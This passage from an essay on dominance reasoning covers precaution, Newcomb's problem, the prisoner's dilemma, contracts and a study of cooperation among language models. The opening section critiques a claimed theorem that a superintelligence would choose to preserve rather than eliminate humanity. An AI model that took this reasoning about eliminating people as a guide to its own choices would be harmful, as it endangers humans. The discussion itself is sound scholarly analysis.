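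Some earlier steps are also weak. θ₁ requires only that γ be lower without humans. A fall from 10 to 9 would satisfy this, but L4 relies on γ falling to zero with nothing to offset the loss. The superintelligence might also obtain diverse minds by creating other AIs, so it has more options than preserving or eliminating humans.

L2 does not follow from L1 either. The complexity in L1 is the length of the shortest program that would produce a given description, and no program can calculate it for every description. A superintelligence could still assign probabilities, and could give θ₁ a probability of one in a million without excluding it. L3 relies on a proven result about the halting problem, that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. But we can prove that many individual programs stop, so the general result does not show that this particular question about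 humanity is unanswerable.

Rafa acknowledges that the theorem applies only to ruin-averse systems, and that the AI systems may have agreed because they learned from similar human writing. Grok voted against the final version. According to the page, the theorem would also fail if the results it uses from Gregory Chaitin, Wald or Nassim Taleb were wrong. But even if those results are correct, a smaller maximum loss does not imply strict dominance.

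### What a repaired argument could prove

A valid version of the theorem would be about a decision rule. Suppose a superintelligence never takes an action that might bring ruin when it has an alternative that cannot. If eliminating humanity might bring ruin and preserving it cannot, the superintelligence will preserve humanity. This conclusion doesn't require any probabilities, but it does require the premise that preserving humanity can never bring ruin, which is much stronger than the claim that preserving humanity takes few resources.

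Preserving humans is strictly dominant only if it is also better whenever they are replaceable. This would hold if eliminating them always took more resources than keeping them, which is the state-by-state condition. It would also hold if the superintelligence disliked risking its own existence, even when the gamble turned out well, and this dislike outweighed the upkeep. Either assumption would give a dominance argument, provided that humans could not ruin the superintelligence.

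An expected-value argument does not need that proviso. Suppose again that ruin is a loss of 1,000,000 and upkeep a loss of 0.001. If humans pose no danger, preserving them is worthwhile as long as eliminating them has more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing ruin. If they might bring ruin themselves, the probability that they are indispensable must exceed the probability that they are lethal by about one in a billion. This could be a strong argument for preservation, but it requires the probabilities that Rafa's argument was meant to avoid. Treating ruin as an infinite loss would not help, because both actions would then have an infinite expected loss.

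### The dispute over precaution

A0 resembles some versions of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for avoiding possible catastrophes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent severe damage. How to turn "better safe than sorry" into a precise principle is highly controversial.

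Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses two versions that the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove inconsistent with other principles of rational choice. Under the first, we should prefer the action that is less likely to be fatal, and be indifferent between actions that are equally likely to be fatal.

| | Fatal | Poor | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10% | 60% | 30% |
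| Action B | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A and B carry the same chance of a fatal result, so the precautionary rule requires indifference between them. But B should be better, because it differs from A only in making a good result more likely and a poor one less likely. A supporter of precaution can avoid this contradiction by using the rule only when the chances of a fatal result differ, and letting other considerations decide when they are equal.

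Peterson's second version is harder to avoid. It rules out an action only if the action is sufficiently more likely to be fatal than the alternative, the fatal results are equally bad, and neither is negligibly unlikely. This conflicts with the idea that large enough improvements in the other possible results can make up for some added risk. Suppose one option has a 5% risk of a fatal result and will otherwise almost certainly turn out poorly, while another has a 6% risk and will otherwise almost certainly turn out very well. If one percentage point is a sufficient difference, the rule forbids the second option however good its likely result is.

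Critics reply that Peterson assumes too much about what we can compare. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objects that his proof treats fatal and non-fatal results as if one could compensate for the other, which supporters of precaution deny. Daniel Steel doubts that anyone could say exactly how much extra risk a given benefit would offset without being arbitrary.

Stewart answers by weakening the assumptions. He asks only which actions are acceptable, so the chooser need not rank every result or compare the likelihood of every event. An action can be acceptable without being better than the alternative or exactly as good. The second contradiction then arises if even one pair of actions includes an acceptable action that is sufficiently more likely to be fatal than the other.

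This answers the objection about exact comparisons, but supporters of the precautionary rule can still keep it. The rule forbids every such action, so they can consistently deny that any acceptable example exists. They must then accept that no benefit, however large, could justify a sufficient increase in the risk of a fatal result. Bishop observes that people take chances all the time, which makes this hard to accept as a general rule, though it may seem more reasonable when the fatal result is the end of a species.

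Stewart also considers using trade-offs first and precaution second. In the philosopher Isaac Levi's approach, the chooser keeps every action that has the highest expected value under at least one probability she considers reasonable. She can then use a second rule, such as maximin, to choose among those actions.

In the first table of this section, preserving has the higher expected value if the probability that the other party is dangerous is below about 66%. A chooser who considers any probability from 50% to 80% reasonable would rule out neither action and would use maximin to choose preserving. If her range were 70% to 90%, only eliminating would remain, even though its worst result is twice as bad as that of preserving.

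## When the two choices are not independent

Comparing two actions one state at a time makes sense only if the choice between them doesn't affect how likely each state is. Suppose a government is deciding whether to arm, and treats war and peace as the two possible states.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −50 | 12 |
| Stay unarmed | −60 | 10 |

Arming is better in both columns, because weapons help in a war and bring some prestige in peacetime. But suppose arming alarms a neighbour and raises the chance of war from 10% to 40%. Arming then has an expected value of −12.8, compared with 3 for staying unarmed. The table compares an armed war with an unarmed war, which leaves out the danger that arming may turn an unarmed peace into an armed war.

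Richard Jeffrey discussed a case in *The Logic of Decision* where the choice may affect which outcome occurs. As the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) explains, someone might argue that nuclear disarmament is the right choice because it gives a better result in both war and peace. A supporter of deterrence can accept both comparisons and still reject the conclusion, because disarming may make war more likely. Jeffrey points out that the argument also needs the premise that war is equally likely whether or not the government disarms. A supporter of disarmament could defend this premise by arguing that nuclear weapons deter some deliberate wars but cause as many accidental ones.

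War is not a proper state in the government's table, because the government partly controls whether it happens. A better table lists the ways the neighbour might respond.

| | Attacks anyway | Never attacks | Attacks only if we arm | Attacks only if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −50 | 12 | −50 | 12 |
| Stay unarmed | −60 | 10 | 10 | −60 |

Arming is worse in the third column, so it is not dominant. The landowner with a forest doesn't face this difficulty, because her decision to cut down the trees has no effect on whether they contain a useful drug.

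### Newcomb's problem

An action can also be correlated with a state that it does not cause. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known example, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. As described in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008), a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box. The predictor has been right 90% of the time.

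| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. But if the predictor is 90% reliable whichever choice the player makes, people who take one box get $900,000 on average, and people who take both get $101,000. These averages are conditional expected values, which weight each result by its probability given the action. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest conditional expected value. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and the player cannot change what is already in the box.

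Schmidtz and Wright show that neither choice dominates if the table's columns are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong." If the predictor is right, taking one box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000. If the predictor is wrong, taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,001,000. These columns have probabilities of 90% and 10% whichever action the player takes, but her choice helps determine whether the prediction is right. In the original table, her choice has no influence on the prediction but is strong evidence of what it was. The dispute is about whether a dominance argument needs columns that are causally or probabilistically independent of the choice.

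Nozick thought influence was what mattered. In his example, Joe's father is either Tom or Stu, and Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to a liking for academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete. Choosing athletics would be evidence that he is not Stu's son, but it could not change who his father was, and Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for that reason. But, as Nozick acknowledged, Joe's preference for academic life should already be as much evidence as his choice. If so, evidential decision theory doesn't tell him to become an athlete either.

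Benford (2010) quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Benford, who worked with Newcomb, says Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

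### The other prisoner as a predictor

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces Newcomb's problem. In his version, each of two prisoners can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves their own $1,000. This is a donation game in which cooperating costs $1,000 and gives the other player $1 million.

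The prisoner's dilemma seems to differ from Newcomb's problem only in having no predictor. Lewis points out that a prediction need not come before the choice, provided the player can't influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that would be good evidence of what she does. Simulating the player would be such a process. Another person in the same position is a rough simulation of her, so the other prisoner's choice can take the place of the prediction.

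To see how good a simulation the other player must be, let *x* be the probability that he cooperates given that she does, and *y* the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Cooperating gives her a conditional expected value of *xb* − *c*, and defecting gives her *yb*. Cooperating therefore has the higher value when

(*x* − *y*)*b* > *c*.

If he makes the same choice as she does with probability *p*, whichever choice that is, then *x* = *p* and *y* = 1 − *p*. The condition becomes

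(2*p* − 1)*b* > *c*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *p* must be greater than two thirds.

| Probability of the same choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| two thirds | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 0.3 |

For Conitzer and Oesterheld's two charitable funds, where *b* is twice *c*, the probability would have to exceed 75%. In Lewis's game, where *b* is a thousand times *c*, 50.05% is enough, so even a poor simulation would do.

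Two players' choices can match often without being correlated. If each independently cooperates 80% of the time, their choices match 68% of the time. But *x* and *y* are then both 0.8, so her choice is no evidence about his, and defecting is better by the full cost *c*. Lewis allows for this by averaging the probability of a match given that she cooperates (here 80%) and the probability of a match given that she defects (20%), which gives 50%, no better than chance.

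### The fallacy of the twins

Lewis thought it rational to defect, by taking the $1,000, however alike the two prisoners were, because taking it would not change the other prisoner's choice. A causal theorist can admit that players who cooperate with their near-copies end up richer on average than those who defect. She would say that the cooperators' partners were more likely to cooperate, and that each cooperator would have been richer still by defecting.

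Binmore uses the name "the fallacy of the twins" for the argument that you should cooperate with someone who thinks like you. The argument is that two rational people with the same problem will reach the same decision, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Since mutual cooperation is better, both should cooperate. Binmore objects that this leaves out the two outcomes in which the players act differently. Unless something forces the twins to act alike, either can defect while the other cooperates. If something did force them, they would in effect be one player choosing between two outcomes, and the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma. Rational players may well reason alike, but in Binmore's view they would then both recognise that defecting is dominant.

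This is a good objection to anyone who infers from rationality alone that the players must match, but the evidential argument doesn't depend on that inference. At *p* = 0.9, the probability of a mismatch is 10% whichever action a player chooses, and cooperating still has the higher expected payoff. An evidential theorist claims only that a player should treat her own choice as evidence about her twin's, not that one twin controls the other. The remaining disagreement, which the payoffs cannot settle, is over whether to use one probability of the other's cooperation for both actions, as in the usual calculation for the prisoner's dilemma, or a different probability for each.

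Schmidtz and Wright side with the causal theorists when the player knows that she has no influence. If like-minded partners reach the same conclusion separately, one partner's cooperation doesn't cause the other's. But if she cannot rule out that her choice affects the prediction in Newcomb's problem, they think she has reason to take only one box. The stakes make this advice easy to accept. If taking one box would gain her $799,000 on average when there is influence and lose her $1,000 when there isn't, she only needs to think the chance of influence is more than 1 in 800. In the donation game with *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, she would need to think it is more than about 42%. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem as a precaution could therefore still defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

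Even if the evidential theorists are right, cooperating is not dominant. It is still worse by *c* whatever the other player chooses, and it has the higher conditional expected value only if *p* is high enough. Relabelling the columns "same choice" and "different choice" doesn't make it dominant either, because cooperating is better in the first column (2 against 0) and worse in the second (−1 against 3). The second column would disappear only if a mismatch were impossible, which would leave a choice between two outcomes, as Binmore says.

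### What people do when they don't know

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested whether people follow dominance reasoning in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Subjects played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in three conditions. Before choosing, they learned that the other player had defected, that he had cooperated, or nothing about his choice. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2024) reports the cooperation rates from this study and from a 2006 replication by Busemeyer and Matthews.

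| | Other had defected | Other had cooperated | Other's choice unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Replication | 9% | 16% | 34% |

If subjects who didn't know the other's choice had weighed the two possibilities, their cooperation rate should have been between 3% and 16%, but it was more than twice the higher figure. A quarter of the subjects defected in both conditions where they knew the other's choice but cooperated when they didn't know it. They violated the sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would choose the same action whether or not something is true should also choose it without knowing.

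These participants behaved as an evidential theorist might. Once a player knows what the other has done, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and both theories recommend defecting. Similarly, Schmidtz and Wright say that they would take both boxes if the opaque one became transparent. Shafir and Tversky suggested a less flattering explanation, quasi-magical thinking, in which people may act as if their reasoning could influence the other player, although they know it can't. The advantages of defecting may also be less clear to someone who hasn't considered each possibility separately.

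Other experiments support the idea that some people don't think the problem through. Busemeyer and colleagues describe two studies by Rachel Croson in which some players had to predict the other player's choice before making their own. In one study, the cooperation rate was 55% among these players and 77.5% among the rest. In the other, the rates were 42.5% and 62.5%. Making a prediction leaves the other's choice as uncertain as before, so it should not much change a careful evidential reasoner's decision.

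Asking for predictions had the opposite effect in an experiment by Blanco and colleagues, where one player moved first and the other could respond. A first mover who defected got 10. One who cooperated got 14 if the second player also cooperated and 7 otherwise, so cooperating earned more on average if the chance of a cooperative response was above 43%. Players put that chance at about 51% on average, and asking them to predict raised cooperation by first movers from 28% to 55%. In both experiments, predicting moved people towards the choice that earned them more. But many players in Croson's studies still cooperated after predicting, so a failure to consider the other player's choice is only part of the explanation.

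### Similar players

The psychologist Ilan Fischer has built a theory of cooperation on the correlation threshold, which he calls subjective expected relative similarity. Each player forms an impression of how likely the other is to make the same choice, and cooperates if this probability is above

(T − S) ÷ (T − S + R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5 ÷ 7, or about 71%. In the donation game, the formula gives the same threshold as before. Fischer intends the theory both as a description of how people behave and as advice on how to play. The two players may disagree about how similar they are, so one may cooperate while the other defects.

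In an experiment with 215 undergraduates, Fischer varied both the threshold and how similar the players thought they were.

| Threshold | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 33% cooperated | 59% cooperated |
| 80% | 25% cooperated | 34% cooperated |

Players cooperated more when they felt similar and when the threshold was lower, as the theory predicts. But neither result shows that they were using their own choices as evidence of what their partners would do. People may care more about those who resemble them, and concern for the other player would also increase cooperation. Telling players that a similar partner had already cooperated could separate the explanations. A player relying on the correlation would then defect, whereas one who cared enough about her partner would still cooperate.

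The effect of the payoffs is equally open to interpretation. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran four one-shot games that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation (R). As R rose, cooperation increased from 23% to 60%, and players expected more of the others to cooperate. A higher R lowers Fischer's threshold, but it also makes cooperating less of a sacrifice for someone who cares about the other player.

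### Players who give themselves away

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) propose a different source of dependence. A player who means to cooperate may believe that if she switches to defecting, the other player might notice, perhaps from her expression, and defect too. Programs that can read each other's code before choosing are an extreme case.

Let *q* be the probability that the other player will cooperate if she does, and λ the probability that he would notice a switch. Cooperating is worth *qb* − *c* to her. If she switches, he cooperates only if he would have done so anyway and fails to notice, so defecting is worth *q*(1 − λ)*b*. Cooperating is therefore better when

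λ*qb* > *c*.

This is the earlier condition with *x* = *q* and *y* = (1 − λ)*q*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a player who is 80% sure that the other will cooperate expects to do better by cooperating only if he believes the other would notice a switch to defection more than about 42% of the time. A causal theorist can accept this argument, because the player believes that defecting would change what the other does, though that belief may be false. In an anonymous experiment played over computers, the players cannot see each other's expressions, and Capraro and Halpern accept that such beliefs are arguably inappropriate there. They suggest that people carry the beliefs over from everyday life, and cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies.

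The model explains why people cooperate less once they know what the other player chose, since that player can no longer react. But it also predicts that nobody will cooperate in that case, so the 16% of Shafir and Tversky's subjects who cooperated after learning that the other player had cooperated must have had some other reason.

It also predicts more cooperation in larger groups, because more people might notice a defection. Take Saijo and Nakamura's common project, with *N* players and a return of *m*. If players expect everyone else to invest either everything or nothing, investing everything is worthwhile when

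λ*qm*(*N* − 1) > 1 − *m*.

With the lower return of 0.7, λ*q* has to be above only about 7% when there are seven players, compared with 43% when there are two. Experiments have found more cooperation in larger groups and when the benefit of cooperating is larger relative to its cost. One prisoner's dilemma experiment found a cooperation rate close to 80% when *b* was ten times *c*.

Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that an earlier theory by Charness and Matthew Rabin predicts all the patterns they consider by assuming that people care about everyone's total payoff and about whoever is worst off. They also say that nobody has measured λ or directly tested whether players in these games think their choices might leak. Without such tests, the model shows only how self-interested players could come to cooperate, not whether real players cooperate for that reason.

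### When restraint invites attack

Dependence can defeat an argument for preserving in the same way. One example is the government discussed earlier, whose shelters make holding strictly dominant against an armed rival.

| | Other holds | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 2 |
| Strike | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the government's intentions may leak. The rival takes restraint for weakness and strikes, but backs down if it discovers that the government is about to strike. If the rival holds 30% of the time when the government holds and 90% of the time when it strikes, the expected value is 2.6 for holding and 2.8 for striking, even though holding is better in both columns. If the same correlation existed without any leak, a causal theorist would still recommend holding, while an evidential theorist would recommend striking.

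The case for holding would be stronger if the rival tended to match the government's choice. If it did so 90% of the time, holding would be worth 3.8 and striking 1.2. But the size of this advantage depends on how the rival behaves, which a dominance argument is supposed to make irrelevant.

If a leak is possible, the columns should list the rival's possible responses, as in the improved table for arming. For example, the rival might strike if the government holds and hold if the government strikes. Holding then yields 2 and striking yields 3, so holding is not dominant. If the rival might respond in any way, holding is dominant only if its worst result is better than the best result of striking. Defecting in the standard prisoner's dilemma fails this test, because its worst result is 1 and the best result of cooperating is 3.

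## Contracts and side payments that make cooperation dominant

In practice, people can often change a game's payoffs before they play it, by signing contracts, handing over deposits or offering to pay each other. If such an arrangement makes defecting expensive enough, cooperating becomes dominant in a game that would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Fines

The simplest arrangement is a fine *f* that a court collects from anyone who defects. The table below shows the row player's payoffs with the fine included, starting from the usual values of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

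| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 − *f* | 1 − *f* |

Cooperating is strictly dominant if the fine *f* is greater than both T − R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and P − S, the gain from defecting on a defector. These gains are 2 and 1, so *f* must be above 2. With a fine of 2.5, a player facing a cooperator gets 2.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a player facing a defector gets −1.5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If the players understand this, nobody defects and the court collects nothing.

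A smaller fine changes the game without making cooperation dominant. At *f* = 1.5, defecting is still better against a cooperator (3.5 versus 3) but not against a defector (−0.5 versus 0), so the game is Chicken. A small fine can also produce a stag hunt. In an example from Fligler's *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), each of two prisoners has a payoff of 11 minus the years he serves. If his partner stays silent, he gets 10 for silence and 11 for confessing. If his partner confesses, he gets 1 for silence and 6 for confessing. Three extra years for confessing would make silence the best reply to silence (10 versus 8) but not to a confession (1 versus 3). Fligler's contract adds six years, which makes silence strictly dominant.

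Courts also fine some cooperators by mistake. If the court fines a share π of defectors and a share ε of cooperators, cooperating is dominant on average only if (π − ε)*f* is above 2. A court that fines 90% of defectors and 10% of cooperators therefore needs a fine above 2.5.

### An outsider who can only make promises

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, consider an outsider who can influence the players only by promising payments that depend on what they do. The players believe her promises. She cannot fine anyone, forbid any action or change the rules.

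In their example, two computer users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and sharing a provider halves its value.

| | Other uses fast | Other uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Use fast | 3 | 6 |
| Use slow | 4 | 2 |

An outsider wants two users to choose different providers, one fast and one slow. She promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast one, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now dominant for the first user, who gets 13 rather than 4 from choosing it if the second user chooses fast, and 6 rather than 2 if the second user chooses slow. The slow provider is dominant for the second user, who gets 4 rather than 3 from choosing it if the first user chooses fast, and 12 rather than 6 if the first user chooses slow. They therefore choose different providers, so the outsider pays nothing.

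Monderer and Tennenholtz call such a scheme a *k*-implementation if it leads rational players to an outcome she wants and costs her at most *k*. For a single outcome *z*, the lowest possible price is

*k*(*z*) = the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by deviating from *z* alone.

She must pay each player at least this gain when *z* occurs, or he would do something else. She never has to pay what she promises for other outcomes, so she can promise as much as she likes. In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by deviating alone, so getting the players to choose one costs her nothing.

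In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 2 by deviating from mutual cooperation, so the price is 4. The outsider could promise 2 to each player if both cooperate, and 1.5 to anyone who cooperates alone.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 1.5 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Cooperating is only weakly dominant here, which is all Monderer and Tennenholtz require. To make it strictly dominant, she must pay each player slightly more than 2, or just over 4 in total. Mutual cooperation raises the players' combined payoff by only 4 (from 2 to 6), less than she would pay, so she needs some further reason to want cooperation. A fine for defecting would also make cooperating strictly dominant, at no cost to her, but she cannot impose one.

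In the stag hunt between two armed sides, holding yields 4 if the other side holds and 0 if it strikes, while striking yields 3 or 1. Suppose a third party promises 2 to any side that holds while the other strikes. Holding then yields 4 or 2 and is strictly dominant for both sides. Because mutual holding was already an equilibrium, the third party would prevent a war that neither side wants without having to pay anything. But this works only if the victim of a strike can still benefit from compensation. If the strike eliminates the victim, no payment can raise its payoff, except perhaps one to survivors it cares about.

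The players must also be unable to make deals with each other. In the provider example, both could use the fast provider and collect 10 from the outsider, which would raise their combined payoff from 10 to 16. If the first user then gave 2 to the second, they would have 11 and 5 instead of 6 and 4.

### Paying people when the contract fails

A public good benefits everyone nearby, including people who did not help pay for it. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a dike that protects a town from flooding.

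| | Others do not help | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| Do not help | 0 | 950 |
| Help | −100 | 900 |

Not helping is strictly dominant because in the left column a helper wastes her effort on a dike that is too low, and in the right column a person can enjoy the dike without working on it. The mayor can solve the problem on the left with an assurance contract, under which work starts only if enough people sign up, so the −100 becomes 0. If he requires everyone's signature before work starts, a refuser gets no dike, and the 950 also becomes 0.

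Signing is now weakly dominant, but it stops being so if it takes any money or effort, even a walk to the town hall, because anyone who expects a neighbour to refuse will then do better to stay at home. Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract solves this by paying the people who signed if the contract fails.

Suppose a landowner will cut down an old forest unless someone buys it for 450. A hundred villagers each value its survival at 10. An entrepreneur offers to buy and preserve the forest if all of them sign a contract. Each signer pays 6 if the contract succeeds and receives 1 from the entrepreneur if it fails.

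| | All 99 others sign | Someone else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 4 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Signing is strictly dominant, and remains so if the walk to the town hall costs less than 1. A villager does not need to trust her neighbours, because she profits even if too few of them sign. When everyone signs, the entrepreneur collects 600, buys the forest and does not pay the bonus. Tabarrok notes that a monopolist would charge each villager almost 10, while competition between entrepreneurs should push the price down towards cost.

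Now suppose the contract needs only 80 signatures.

| | Fewer than 79 others sign | Exactly 79 others sign | 80 or more others sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If 80 others sign, the forest survives anyway and refusing is better by 6, so signing is not dominant. Tabarrok shows that exactly 80 villagers sign in equilibria without randomising, but each villager would prefer to be one of the 20 who pay nothing. If the entrepreneur could fence the park and exclude non-signers, non-signers would get 0 instead of 10, and signing would be dominant at any threshold. That would not work for people who simply want the forest to exist, because they benefit from its survival without entering it.

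If a contract requires every signature, a single refusal makes it fail. A villager who values the forest at only 5 would lose 1 by signing when everyone else does. If she refuses, the landowner fells the forest and the entrepreneur owes the other 99 villagers 1 each. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts can rarely raise much money, because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. In Tabarrok's model of this problem, values are private and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an entrepreneur who ignores production costs and maximises profit will require about half the signatures. In a large group, the contract then succeeds only half the time.

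In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok reports that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. This is encouraging, though a bonus could help fund a public good without making contributing the dominant choice.

### Payments between the players

The players can also pay each other. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) describe the economist Hal Varian's compensation mechanism, in which each player first promises to pay the other a certain amount for cooperating. Both players then see the promises and play the game.

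| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 2.1 |
| Defect | 2.9 | 1 |

Cooperating is strictly dominant, and the two payments cancel out when both players cooperate.

However, no particular promise is dominant. If the other player promises 2.1, a player does best to promise just over 2, which is enough to make him cooperate. If he promises nothing, she does best to promise just over 1 and then defect. He will cooperate because this gives him slightly more than the 1 he would get from mutual defection, and she will get almost 4. Varian's result therefore relies on subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply from every point in the game onwards.

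The second stage may not have a dominant action either. In the unequal prisoner's dilemmas that Charness, Frechette and Qin tested in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, every pair of payments that could support cooperation in such an equilibrium produced a coordination game. For example, if each of Fligler's two prisoners promises the other 2 for staying silent, their prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which silence is the best reply to silence (10 against 9) but not to a confession (3 against 6).

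Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested a mechanism that let subjects offer to pay each other to cooperate. They found encouraging support for it, but also some evidence that subjects' tastes for cooperation and fairness may play a part. Cooperation in such an experiment therefore doesn't prove that the payments alone caused it.

Varian's players can promise payment only for the other player's cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, allow promises that also depend on the promiser's own action. They find that the results are not always efficient, even if everyone is fully informed and contracts cost nothing to write. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, use an unequal game of Chicken to explain the problem.

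| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Go straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest combined payoff is 3, when the row driver swerves and the other goes straight. But suppose the row driver promises to pay the other 20 if this happens. Her payoff there falls from 1 to −19, so going straight becomes dominant for her, and the apparently generous promise commits her to aggression. The other driver then does best to swerve, so the row driver gets 2 instead of 1, while the combined payoff falls to 2.

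The same trick defeats Varian's bargain in the running example. Suppose the other player has promised to pay her 2.1 if she cooperates. She promises to pay him 10 if she cooperates, and 1.1 if she defects while he cooperates. Defecting is now dominant for her. His best reply is to cooperate, which gives him 1.1 instead of 1. She then gets 3.9 instead of the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation.

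### Promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how much a player can promise at once. In each round, the players make binding promises that everyone can see. Another round follows only if all players agree. Otherwise, they play the game with the promises made so far in force. Suppose the original game is as follows.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
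| Play A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Play B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Both playing B gives the highest combined payoff, but the column player would lose 3. In each of six rounds, the row player therefore promises to pay the column player 1 more if both play B, which brings the payoffs from B to 4 for the row player and 3 for the column player. If either player deviates, they stop making promises and both play A. This threat remains credible throughout because one round's promises are too small to make A a bad reply to A.

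Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, small steps like these can achieve any division of the highest combined payoff that leaves everyone better off than in an equilibrium of the original game. This result concerns equilibria, and at the end of the example a player who expects the other to play A should still play A. Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider could make B strictly dominant for both players, at no cost, by promising 3 to anyone who played B alone. B would then yield 1 against A and 4 or 3 against B.

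### Losing money without paying anyone

Under Fligler's "losing contracts", a player who defects gives up some of her own payoff, and nobody else receives it. To make cooperation dominant, the loss must exceed her largest gain from defecting, as a fine would have to. Destroying the money avoids the new temptations that a penalty paid to another player can create, though it may seem wasteful.

Fligler gives an example with three players, who get 7, 7 and 11 if they all cooperate. If only the first player defects, they get 16, 5 and 3. A penalty of 10 paid to the second player would change this to 6, 15 and 3, so the first player would lose by defecting unless someone compensated her. The second player could do so by offering her 4 to defect, which would leave them with 10 and 11 instead of 7 each. If the 10 were destroyed instead of paid to the second player, the first two players would have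 only 11 between them, less than the 14 they get by cooperating, so they could not both gain.

The players must still decide whether to sign. Suppose a contract makes anyone who signs it lose 2.5 for defecting, whatever the other player does. In the running example, signers then cooperate and non-signers defect.

| | Other signs | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 3 | 0 |
| Refuse | 5 | 1 |

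This is the original prisoner's dilemma again, with refusing as the dominant action. Fligler solves this by having the contract take effect only if everyone signs. Refusing then yields 1 whatever the other player does, while signing yields 3 if the other player signs and 1 if he refuses.

Fligler calls signing strictly dominant under this rule. By the usual definition it is only weakly dominant, because signing makes no difference if someone else refuses. Tabarrok's refund bonus would make it strictly dominant. If an outsider paid 0.1 to anyone who signed a contract that the other player refused, signing would yield 3 if the other player also signed and 1.1 if not. The outsider would never have to pay, because both players would sign.

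### Contracts between language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of supporting cooperation between AI language models. The researchers told the models to maximise their own points in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price.

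The six models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. In the one-shot games, the five newer models defected in nearly all cases, and usually in every one. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20% of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another with the same partner. In the reputation games, partners changed each round, and the models saw a partner's recent record. With mediators, players could delegate to a mediator that acted for them according to a published plan. Contracts set payments between players based on their actions. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

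The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
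| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

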